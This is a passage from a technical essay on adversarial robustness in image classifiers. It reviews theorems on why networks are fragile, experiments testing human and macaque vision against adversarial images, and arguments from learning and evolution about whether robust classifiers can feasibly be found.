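Fast algorithms can find the robust networks in these theorems, so the theorems are not hardness results. Vardi and colleagues give an explicit formula for their network, in which each unit's weights are one training example multiplied by a constant and all units have the same threshold. For the clusters, a program could group the training examples by distance, average each group and build one unit from each average. Only gradient descent on unaltered examples fails here, whereas the hardness account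 requires every feasible algorithm to fail.

The proofs show that ordinary training can miss a robust network that is easy to find, but it is uncertain how much they explain about photographs. Image networks have many more layers than the networks in the proofs, their training stops long before the weights reach their limiting proportions, and photographs do not form a few dozen round clusters at right angles to one another.

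Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, suspect a different part of ordinary training, the practice of adjusting all layers at once using the error at the output. They trained each layer separately to keep images of the same class close together, and accuracy under attack then fell more slowly. However, their main results use only a single-step attack and random noise, on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, so stronger attacks might undo the gain.

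### Fragility before any training

Networks have adversarial examples even before training, while their weights are still random. The simplest case is a linear classifier whose d weights are random numbers of typical size 1. For a fixed image x, the weighted sum w·x typically has a size of about ‖x‖, while the list of weights w has a length of about √d. The shortest change that flips the sign of the sum has length

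|w·x| / ‖w‖ ≈ ‖x‖/√d.

For a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image this is 27.7/55.4 = 0.5, which happens to be the usual ℓ2 budget.

Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that random networks with several layers are about as fragile if each layer is narrower than the one before. Other theorists later removed the condition on width, but the results still covered only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the previous layer and the same weights apply to every patch.

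*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses concentration of measure to extend the results to convolutional networks. The argument is simplest for units that reverse their output when their input changes sign. If the first layer has random weights, suitable rotations of the input don't change the probability of either class. The network splits the rotated versions of an image evenly between the two classes, so by concentration almost every version is close to one that the network puts in the other class. A longer argument covers ReLU networks. The proof shows that adversarial examples exist but doesn't give a way to find them.

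Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step flips the answer with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, essentially the shortest possible. Their proof sketch relies on three facts, each true with high probability. The output for a given image has size at most a. The gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the image, has length at least C. The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the image. A gradient step of length 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3, enough to carry it past zero. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from one layer to the next, and smooth units, which excludes ReLU.

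Training can change the properties that make random networks fragile. An untrained network's output is small relative to its sensitivity to input changes, and training can move the output further from zero or reduce the sensitivity. Vardi and colleagues note that properties of random networks may not hold for trained ones. The ResNet-50 networks of Ilyas and colleagues show that architecture alone doesn't cause the fragility. Under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, their accuracy was 0% after ordinary training and 71% after adversarial training. The theorems about random networks may explain why training starts from a fragile network, but they don't rule out robust weights or show that such weights are hard to find.

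### More features than dimensions

A network may also be vulnerable because it learns more features than it has room to represent separately. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent more features if some of the directions are not at right angles, which is called superposition. Superposition causes few errors on ordinary inputs if only a few features are present at a time.

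An attacker can shift the network's reading of one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. Suppose 100 equally strong features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible. A change of length ε to the 100 inputs can then shift the reading of one feature by √(100/20)·ε, or about 2.2ε. If every feature had its own dimension, the shift would be at most ε.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on 30 small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct all 100. They varied how often the features appeared, from always to 10% of the time, and the networks stored more features when the features were rarer. They then attacked each network with changes of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in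 pairs pointing in opposite directions. The correlation between vulnerability and superposition was about 0.99 with an attack designed for these networks.

They also trained the small networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. For equally rare features, these networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one example they examined closely, the average overlap was about half that of the ordinary network. Some of the robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

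Nobody can measure or control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study it in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

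The ResNet18 results show that robust training affects this indirect measure, but not that superposition affects robustness. A network that had dropped the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues would also have fewer features to store, which might make it easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that there may be other causes and that they can't tell how much superposition contributes.

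If superposition is the main cause, a robust network needs more units to store the same number of features. Needing more units would not by itself make the right weights hard to find.

### How large a robust network has to be

In 2019 Nakkiran constructed tasks in which a simple classifier can be accurate but only a more complex one can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues note that these tasks also contain a faint signal that encodes the label.

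Prach and Lampert's artificial task can be modified so that the label is the product of the 1,000 random coordinates instead of a random function of them. Once an attacker erases the faint last coordinate, no linear classifier gets more than about 51% right, because flipping any one random coordinate reverses the label but rarely reverses the sign of a weighted sum. A larger network can withstand any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1 by rounding the random coordinates and multiplying them.

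The robust classifier here is also easy to learn. Even if the label depended on an unknown subset of the coordinates, a fast algorithm could find the subset by solving linear equations. A linear classifier fails only because it is too simple, and a larger network would fix this. In some of Nakkiran's tasks, though, the robust classifier has to be exponentially larger, and so would be infeasible to run.

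Bubeck and Sellke proved a more general lower limit on size in 2021, known as the law of robustness. It concerns a network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the ℓ2 length of the change in the input that caused it. A small L means that the output varies smoothly. Suppose there are n training examples in d dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1, and their labels contain some random noise. If a network with p weights fits the labels so closely that it has fitted part of the noise, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

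L ≥ √(nd/p).

A network can fit n labels with about n weights, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd weights, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 10 million weights would have a Lipschitz constant L of at least √(154/10) ≈ 3.9, and lowering L to 1 would take about 154 million weights.

The theorem assumes that the data concentrate much as points on a high-dimensional sphere do, so the effective dimension of photographs may matter more than their number of colour values. Replacing d with Prach and Lampert's estimate of CIFAR-10's effective dimension, 28, reduces nd to 1.4 million, and many image networks have more weights than that.

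Even with the full dimension, the limit is weak for perturbations of the usual size. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 is about 1.8% of the length of a mid-grey image. An L of 55 is small enough to keep the resulting change in output to at most 1, and the formula then requires only about 50,000 weights. The omitted constants could raise this number considerably, but the law still gives little reason to think that present networks are too small to be robust on CIFAR-10.

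The limit applies to every network that fits the data this closely, no matter how long it took to find the weights, so it is not evidence of computational hardness. Exceeding the limit does not guarantee robustness either. On the clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied, gradient descent produces a network that is vulnerable to adversarial examples, no matter how many units the network has.

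## Experiments on how robust human vision is

Human vision is the usual evidence that a robust image classifier can exist. Since 2018, researchers have tested how well people withstand adversarial attacks, and some have also attacked recording sites in a monkey's brain. PGD needs a network's weights, and nobody can read the equivalent in a person, so researchers compute each attack on an artificial network and test whether it also works on people. Attacks often transfer from one network to another.

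### Attacks computed on ordinary networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave people very little time to look at each picture. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They put a layer in front of the networks that blurs the outer parts of a picture as the eye does. They limited changes to 32/255 in ℓ∞, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Changes this large are visible on a screen, but people with enough time can generally still tell what the picture shows.

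The 38 observers saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut visual processing short. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some pictures contained a change that pushed the networks towards the wrong answer. Others contained the same kind of change turned upside down, which has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that were not used to compute the changes, the upright changes succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones altered fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

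The upright changes also caused more errors in people than the flipped changes did. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported the experiment again and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues also included trials on which both buttons were wrong, such as an aeroplane pushed towards "dog" when the choice was between cat and dog. People chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. A greater loss of picture quality could explain the extra errors, but it would not explain this preference.

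These attacks generally did not fool people who had unlimited time, although *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that common attacks do fool people even then. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright changes and 8.9% with the flipped ones. The researchers concede that part of the effect may come from changes that hide telling details.

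Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people do better with more time, but their experiment does not distinguish between them. The brain has many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack, and once these connections have time to act, they may make people more robust. Alternatively, people may remain highly vulnerable even with more time, but attacks computed on networks without feedback may not transfer to them.

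In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can guess the wrong label a network gives an image. They told participants that a machine had labelled each image and that some labels were surprising, then asked them which label it had given. The first of their eight experiments used 48 artificial patterns that AlexNet, an early deep network, had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it labelled "bagel". Given a choice between the network's label and a random one, participants picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected from random guessing.

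Zhou and Firestone also tested people on handwritten digits that an attacker had altered until a network misread them. People still see the original digit in such images, so the experiment asked them to guess which digit the network had read the image as instead. 89% of people did better than chance, but this figure includes anyone who beat chance, however slightly. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a critique by Dujmović and others, who argue that the agreement between people and networks is weak and depends on the choice of images and the experiment's design.

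Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to pick a label, and the label can't show the difference. Their observers noticed a resemblance, mostly without being fooled by it. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see even a resemblance in fainter attacks, such as the one on the panda photograph.

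Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much fainter changes affect people. Each trial showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as the observer liked. In one version of the experiment, with 389 people, the attack had pushed one copy of, say, a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others, so a general preference for the sharper or cleaner copy would not have made their choices match the attack more often overall.

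With a perturbation budget of 2/255, participants made the choice the attacker intended 52% of the time. Averaged over budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, the figure was between 55% and 57%. A network that was not used to compute the attack made the intended choice 85.3% of the time at 2/255.

Suppose the attack determines the observer's choice in a share s of the trials and the observer guesses in the rest. The observer then makes the choice the attacker intended in a share s + (1 − s)/2 of all trials. At a perturbation size of 2/255, this gives s = 4% for people and 71% for the network.

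People made few errors when they had to name what a single altered picture showed, even at 16/255. The 4% is not a rate of misclassification, because someone can find one copy of an omelette picture slightly more like a cat and still call every copy an omelette, which would give them perfect robust accuracy on those pictures. The experiment shows that people are sensitive to some of the patterns that fool networks, but the effect is far too weak to change the category they see.

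### Attacks computed on adversarially trained networks

The effect is much larger when the attack is computed on an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed attacks on four versions of ResNet50, one trained normally and three trained to resist ℓ2 changes of length 1, 3 or 10. They showed each picture to people recruited online (119 in total) for 200 milliseconds, without a masking pattern. Participants then chose one of nine categories, with no time limit: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

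Their budgets are in ℓ2, while most benchmarks for photographs use ℓ∞. If an attacker changes each of D colour values by at most ε, then

‖z‖₂ ≤ ε√D.

The pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, so D is 150,528. The distance between an all-black and an all-white picture is √D, or about 388.

| ℓ∞ budget | Greatest ℓ2 length at 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3.0 |
| 4/255 (usual for ImageNet) | 6.1 |
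| 8/255 (usual for CIFAR-10) | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 |
| 32/255 | 48.7 |

Gaziv and colleagues describe their largest effects at an ℓ2 budget of 30. Spread evenly, a change of that length alters every value by about 20/255, which is two and a half times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and five times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12.2, but an ℓ2 attack of that length may concentrate on a few values and alter them by far more than 8/255.

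At this budget, attacks computed on the ordinary network hardly affected people. With attacks computed on the network trained at length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Random guessing among nine categories would miss it 89% of the time, so people identified the original category about as rarely as they would by chance. The effect was similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on the very short viewing times of the 2018 experiment.

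Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a chosen category. At a budget of 30, people reported that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending the picture with a photograph from the chosen category had no noticeable effect within the same budget. The attack also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet, with a rate of 55%. The rate first passed 10% at a budget of about 9, so some steering begins at ℓ2 lengths that an 8/255 attack can also reach.

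Gaziv and colleagues also showed the pictures to a second network with the same design and training but different random starting weights. This made the comparison with people fair, because neither the people nor this network had been the direct target of the perturbations. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large to be disrupted at the same rate. By this measure, people are more robust than this kind of adversarially trained network, but the difference is far smaller than that between people and ordinary networks.

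It is less clear whether these people were wrong, because a large enough change can make a picture show something else, and the new answer is then correct. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, cite a demonstration by Tramèr and others that an ℓ2 budget above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting in an object from another class, without any model of vision. At a budget of 30, some of the altered pictures may no longer show their original class, which would make them invalid as adversarial images. Random changes of length 30 don't alter people's answers, but a random change is a very weak attack.

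A follow-up, *L-WISE* (2024), used a model to make small changes that strengthened a picture's true category, and people classified the enhanced pictures more accurately. Some of the changes seem to have added objects rather than clarified existing ones. In one picture, what looked like a whole extra antelope appeared in the foreground.

### Fragile neurons and stable behaviour

A year before the experiment with nine categories, Guo and colleagues attacked a macaque's visual system more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. An electrode at each site picked up electrical pulses from nearby neurons. The monkey saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, and the researchers counted the pulses between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

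They defined a site's sensitivity to a picture x as the largest change in its response r that an attack within the budget can cause:

s(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)|.

They averaged this over many pictures and divided the average by the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered pictures. This let them compare a site's pulse counts with the outputs of units in an artificial network.

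The maximum is easy to search for in a network but not in a brain. Guo and colleagues therefore built a substitute from an adversarially trained ResNet50 with 21 outputs, one for each site. They attacked the substitute, showed the monkey the resulting pictures, retrained the substitute on the recorded responses, and repeated this over six days. Between the second and sixth days, the response changes they achieved at an ℓ2 budget of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7. They might have found larger changes with a better substitute, so the measured sensitivity is a lower bound.

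The brain sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet50. But they were slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two adversarially trained networks, even though only the networks faced exact white-box attacks.

The researchers also found which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories each site responded to most and least strongly. They then searched for changes to pictures from the weakest category that would raise the site's response. Changes with an ℓ2 length of about 2.5 to 4 typically raised it to the level for the strongest category. At a length of 10, which is below the 12.2 that an 8/255 change can reach, the sites fired at an average of 310 pulses per second, compared with 216 for their strongest categories. These pictures usually didn't look like members of the strongest category.

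In a separate test, 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and reported whether they were identical. When the pictures differed by one of these attacks with a length of 1, people were right 51% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a larger change, with a length of √3, or about 1.73. Yet the monkey's neurons responded to attacks of length 1.

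Recognition appears stable although the neurons it depends on are easy to disturb. Guo and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The first is that primates' recognition is not robust after all, and nobody had attacked it well enough to notice. Gaziv and colleagues later found large effects in people, which gives this some support, although those effects required much larger changes to the images. The second is that some unknown mechanism corrects errors, either across many neurons or in a later part of the brain.

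The attacks targeted one site at a time, and misleading one site does not necessarily mislead a decision that depends on thousands. But adding up the responses of many neurons would not be enough protection if an attacker could push them all in the harmful direction at once, as in the panda attack. Recordings from 21 separately attacked sites cannot show whether a small change can do this to a whole population of neurons in a brain.

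Comparisons with the macaque brain also depend on what researchers measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Networks with similar adversarial training closely resembled each other despite having different architectures, but they differed from the macaque's visual cortex. A network's units can therefore be about as sensitive as neurons without representing images in the same way.

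### Pictures on which people and robust networks disagree

The attacks described so far start from a photograph and change it by no more than a set amount. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) asked whether robust networks also draw the boundaries between categories where people do, including for images unlike any photograph. They searched for images on which two robust networks confidently disagree, then asked people to choose between the networks' answers.

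They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks called ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, these had robust accuracies between 42% and 62%. For each pair of networks, the researchers picked two different classes, A and B, from a list of eight that included lion, race car and container ship. A generative model called BigGAN produced candidate pictures, and a search program adjusted the model's inputs to minimise

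−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

Here f(A | x) is the probability that one network gives to class A for picture x, and g(B | x) is the probability that the other gives to class B. The sum is small only when both probabilities are high, so that the networks confidently classify the picture differently. The search did not use gradients. It worked through a generative model, so the pictures contained shapes resembling objects rather than meaningless texture.

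Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168, so every picture received ten judgements. Participants had unlimited time, chose between the two classes, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Network | Agreement with people on pictures that targeted it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
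| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

An individual's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The networks' agreement with people stayed close to 50%, even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way and on answers that people gave with certainty. When Reznik and colleagues accounted for the strength of each preference, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, agreed weakly with people.

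This result is partly a consequence of the design. On every picture the two targeted networks give opposite answers, so a person's choice always agrees with exactly one of them. Average agreement across the four networks must therefore be about 50%, and one network can do better only if others do worse. One network could still have matched people closely. When Reznik and colleagues simulated observers whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network agreed with them on 85.5% to 87.9% of the trials that targeted it. In the real experiment, none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the others.

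This constraint does not apply to networks that the search had not targeted. When the researchers tested each of the four targeted networks on pictures made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench on all the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, networks with higher clean or robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

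The 14-point gap may exaggerate how unusual the networks are, because the search selected pictures that divide robust networks but not pictures that divide people, and similar networks tend to share weaknesses. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have their own weaknesses, which an experiment could reveal only by targeting them.

The study also doesn't show that the networks fail within their perturbation budgets. Its pictures could lie anywhere in image space, and adversarial training doesn't directly teach a network where to put the boundary between a lion and a race car in the space between photographs. All the networks were developed for the 4/255 benchmark, so other kinds of robust training might produce boundaries closer to people's.

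*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also found that people and networks agree only in part. People were good at classifying pictures designed to excite the output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50 as strongly as possible. But when the researchers looked for very different pictures that left a unit's response unchanged, the pictures they found did not fully match what people or other networks recognised.

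Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looked for large changes that make a picture unrecognisable to people while a network still classifies it correctly. The usual attack looks for a small change that alters the network's answer. Borji's method raises the network's confidence in the original class while keeping the altered picture at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled every picture correctly even when the change had an ℓ2 length of about 16, which is about 74/255 per value if spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values.

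In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on unaltered pictures to 8% at the largest distance, where people chose "cannot tell" on 83% of trials. The 8% is based on only 12 judgements, and random noise of the same length reduced accuracy to 5%, so the pilot doesn't show that the attack impairs people more than noise does. It does show that a network can keep giving the original label after people can no longer read the picture. An adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 45% also kept the original label on all the pictures.

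### The missing white-box attack on people

To find out by trial and error how each colour value in a picture affects a person's answer, an experimenter would have to change each of the 150,528 values in turn and check whether the answer changed. At two seconds per trial, one step of an attack on one picture would take more than 80 hours, and Gaziv and colleagues ran up to 2,000 steps per attack on their networks. The method would also fail, because changing one value almost never changes what a person reports.

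The success of an attack on people therefore depends on how closely the substitute network resembles human vision. A successful attack shows that people are sensitive to the change, provided that the picture still shows its original class, but a failed one may only mean that the substitute suggested the wrong change. At the same budget of 30, attacks from an ordinary ResNet50 hardly affected people, while attacks from an adversarially trained ResNet50 disrupted about 90% of their answers.

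The experiments on people thus give only an upper bound on human robust accuracy. A better attack can lower that bound, but no experiment has established a level below which accuracy cannot fall. Researchers can prove such a lower bound for 1-Lipschitz networks, but nobody can describe the human visual system precisely enough to prove one for people.

Guo and colleagues proposed tightening the upper bound by retraining a substitute on people's answers to its attacks and repeating the process, as they had done with the monkey's neurons. If increasingly accurate substitutes all failed to fool people, that would be stronger evidence of robustness than a single failed attack, though not a guarantee.

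## What human vision shows about finding a robust classifier

Despite this uncertainty, theorists use human vision as evidence that a robust image classifier can exist. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People recognise objects in photographs accurately.
2. Small changes to a photograph do not alter what people see in it.
3. The brain is a physical device of limited size and speed.
4. So an efficient robust classifier for photographs exists.

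Bubeck and colleagues used the first two premises to argue against the view that no robust classifier exists. They wrote that people seem to be robust with a low but nonzero error rate. In a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, the smoothness L of a generative model limits how robust any classifier can be. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that if people are robust, L may have to be so large for real photographs that this limit hardly matters. Degwekar and colleagues described people as efficient robust classifiers, which also requires the third premise.

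That premise is easy to accept, but a limited amount of computation can still be large. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the human brain at just under 10¹¹ neurons, and the computation needed to simulate each one at between 1,000 and 1.2 million arithmetic operations per second, depending on the level of detail. By these figures, a whole brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, or at least 2 × 10¹³ during a glance of a fifth of a second. A ResNet50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per picture. Much of the brain is busy with other things during that glance, but the argument would still hold if a robust classifier needed a thousand times more computation than present networks.

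### What the argument leaves open

If the premises are true, they rule out two of the five answers, namely that no robust classifier exists and that one exists but is infeasible to run. They rule these out only for the perturbation sizes and accuracies that people reach. Adversarial training has already produced an efficient classifier with 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so human vision provides further evidence only if people would do better than that under an equally strong attack.

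The argument doesn't count against the hardness account, which itself assumes that an efficient robust classifier exists. In the trapdoor task of Bubeck and colleagues, anyone who holds the key has such a classifier, but no fast learner can find it. Observing a key holder may not help either. In the task that Degwekar and colleagues built from a pseudorandom function, a learner could record the key holder's answers to any inputs it chose and still be unable to predict the answer to a new one. People could be like the key holder when they classify photographs. Whether they are depends on how they came to see so well.

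### Learning to see

Children learn to tell cats from dogs within a few years, using only the computation of one brain and the examples they happen to see. If what they learn is robust, then a robust classifier can feasibly be learned, and the hardness account is wrong about vision.

Published estimates of the computation a brain performs in a lifetime come from attempts to forecast AI progress. Epoch AI explains that these forecasts treat the brain as a "proof of concept" for how much computation is enough. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives a figure of about 10²⁷ operations and cites a median of 10²⁸ from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of computation per neuron imply less, roughly 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations over twenty years. All these figures cover everything the brain does, not just vision. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations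 per second would need about 30 years to perform 10²⁷, which is expensive but feasible.

A child's visual experience is larger than it seems, so it is poor evidence that a small dataset is enough for robustness. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, showed about five glimpses of a scene per second to imitate natural viewing in monkeys. At that rate, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day has had nearly 400 million glimpses by age five, about 8,000 times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. Many of these glimpses are nearly identical and hardly any come with a label, but Zhai and colleagues found that unlabelled images also improve robustness.

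A child's data also differ in kind from labelled photographs. When a cat walks across a room, its image changes from moment to moment while the cat stays the same, so the child can learn which kinds of change to ignore. Touch gives a second source of information about shape. A child can also act, by picking something up or walking round it, and for some tasks acting makes learning much easier. Suppose that a label depends on whether an unknown group of bits contains an odd number of ones, and that some labels are wrong at random. Finding the group from random examples is the parity problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. A learner who can choose the inputs can flip one bit at a time, repeat each trial a few times to average out the noise, and see which bits affect the label.

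If something similar is true of vision, robust recognition could be feasible to learn from a child's experience but not from labelled photographs. Computational hardness could then still explain why networks trained on CIFAR-10 are vulnerable, but the practical remedy would be to collect different data.

### What evolution may have supplied

Children also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, and it may already contain the equivalent of a key. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each holding at most two bits, so a 2,048-bit key would take up about a thousand letters. A finished classifier is less likely to fit, since a network with 10⁸ weights of 32 bits would fill more than half the genome. If evolution supplied the decisive part, it was probably something compact, such as a wiring plan or a learning rule. A child's quick progress would then show only that vision is easy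 to learn for someone who already has that part.

The obvious reply is that evolution had to find this innate part, and evolution is itself a search with limited resources. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, made this idea precise. In his model, an organism carries a circuit r that answers +1 or −1 in each situation x, and the best possible answers form an ideal function f. The organism's performance is

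Σₓ f(x) · r(x) · D(x),

where D(x) is how often situation x occurs. Each generation tries a moderate number of variants, and selection favours those with better total performance. Selection has no access to single situations, only to this total. Valiant showed that anything that can evolve in this way can also be learned with statistical queries. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, reports that, depending on how one scores performance, evolution is either exactly as powerful as statistical queries or as powerful as a restricted kind of them.

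The reply therefore applies directly to Bubeck's comb task, which a statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to solve. Evolution in Valiant's model could not have solved a task like that. If people are robust to adversarial examples, and evolution found the decisive part of what makes them robust, then robust vision must be easier than the comb task.

Valiant's model may underrate evolution, however. According to Complexity Digest's summary of *Evolution is exponentially more powerful with frequency-dependent selection*, it leaves out the interactions between evolving organisms. If these interactions make evolution much more powerful, its success no longer shows that statistical queries would be enough to find robust vision, though it still shows that some physical process found it within the resources of one planet.

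Those resources were vast. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites Cotra's estimate that animal nervous systems have performed about 10⁴¹ operations since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate their own upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ by converting the solar energy that reached the Earth into computation at the human body's rate. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 300 trillion years to perform 10⁴⁰ operations.

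That much computation rules out only some versions of the hardness account. Trying every 256-bit key takes about 10⁷⁷ steps, so evolution could not have found such a key without a shortcut or extraordinary luck. But a learning algorithm that takes n¹¹ steps would need only about 2 × 10³⁸ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has n = 3,072 values. Evolution could have performed that many steps, though no laboratory could. The reply therefore doesn't rule out the milder version, in which robust learning is possible but takes an extremely large amount of computation.

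The budget is a poor guide to how much computation the search requires, because most of evolution's computation did not contribute to it. Evolution also produced immune systems and digestion, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that engineers might need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation, and find no good basis for choosing between these figures. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring the 10⁴⁰ operations down to 10¹⁵, which one modern AI chip can perform in about a second.

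Evolution may have found robust vision by luck, and this is hard to rule out. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if it does so on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If intelligent observers need robust vision, they will always find that it evolved too. Shulman and Bostrom partly address this problem by looking at abilities that evolved more than once, because observers aren't guaranteed to find their own abilities outside their own ancestry. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and both lineages later developed elaborate eyes and large nervous systems. But all eyes use light-sensitive proteins that this ancestor already had, and good eyesight doesn't prove that an octopus would withstand an adversarial attack. Shulman and Bostrom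 also conclude from the timing of evolution that fewer than eight extremely unlikely steps preceded human intelligence, which still allows robust vision to have been one of them.

### Whether people are really robust

All of this depends on the second premise, and a better attack on people could still refute it.

Recordings from monkeys give some reason for doubt. Guo and colleagues had disturbed only one site at a time, but in 2025 Gaziv and colleagues pushed the activity of groups of about ten sites in a chosen direction at once. They recorded responses to photographs on one day, fitted a network to them overnight, and showed the monkey altered photographs the next day. The changes to the photographs were nearly invisible, but on average they moved the group's activity in the chosen direction by 2.7 times its normal spread, about two and a half times as far as in unintended directions.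 The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, so the experiment doesn't show whether they mistook what they saw. Ten sites are also a tiny sample of the neurons behind a decision. The evidence from people is thinner. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), which uses brain scans, describes the effect of such targeted noise on the scanned responses as unknown.

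People might also have weaknesses that nobody can feasibly find. Degwekar and colleagues argue that such weaknesses would not be a problem. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg and others, 2019) defines a form of robustness that requires protection only against feasible attacks. People may well be robust by that standard, but this wouldn't show that a classifier can withstand every change within the budget, which is what the five answers are about.

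The secrecy of the brain's wiring doesn't fully explain people's advantage. In the experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, the attacker had no access to the test network either, yet the faintest changes steered it far more often than they steered people. So the evidence supports a weaker premise, that an efficient classifier can withstand transferred attacks far better than ordinary networks do. It doesn't establish 90% or any other level of accuracy against an attacker who knows the brain's wiring.

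### When people decide the right answer

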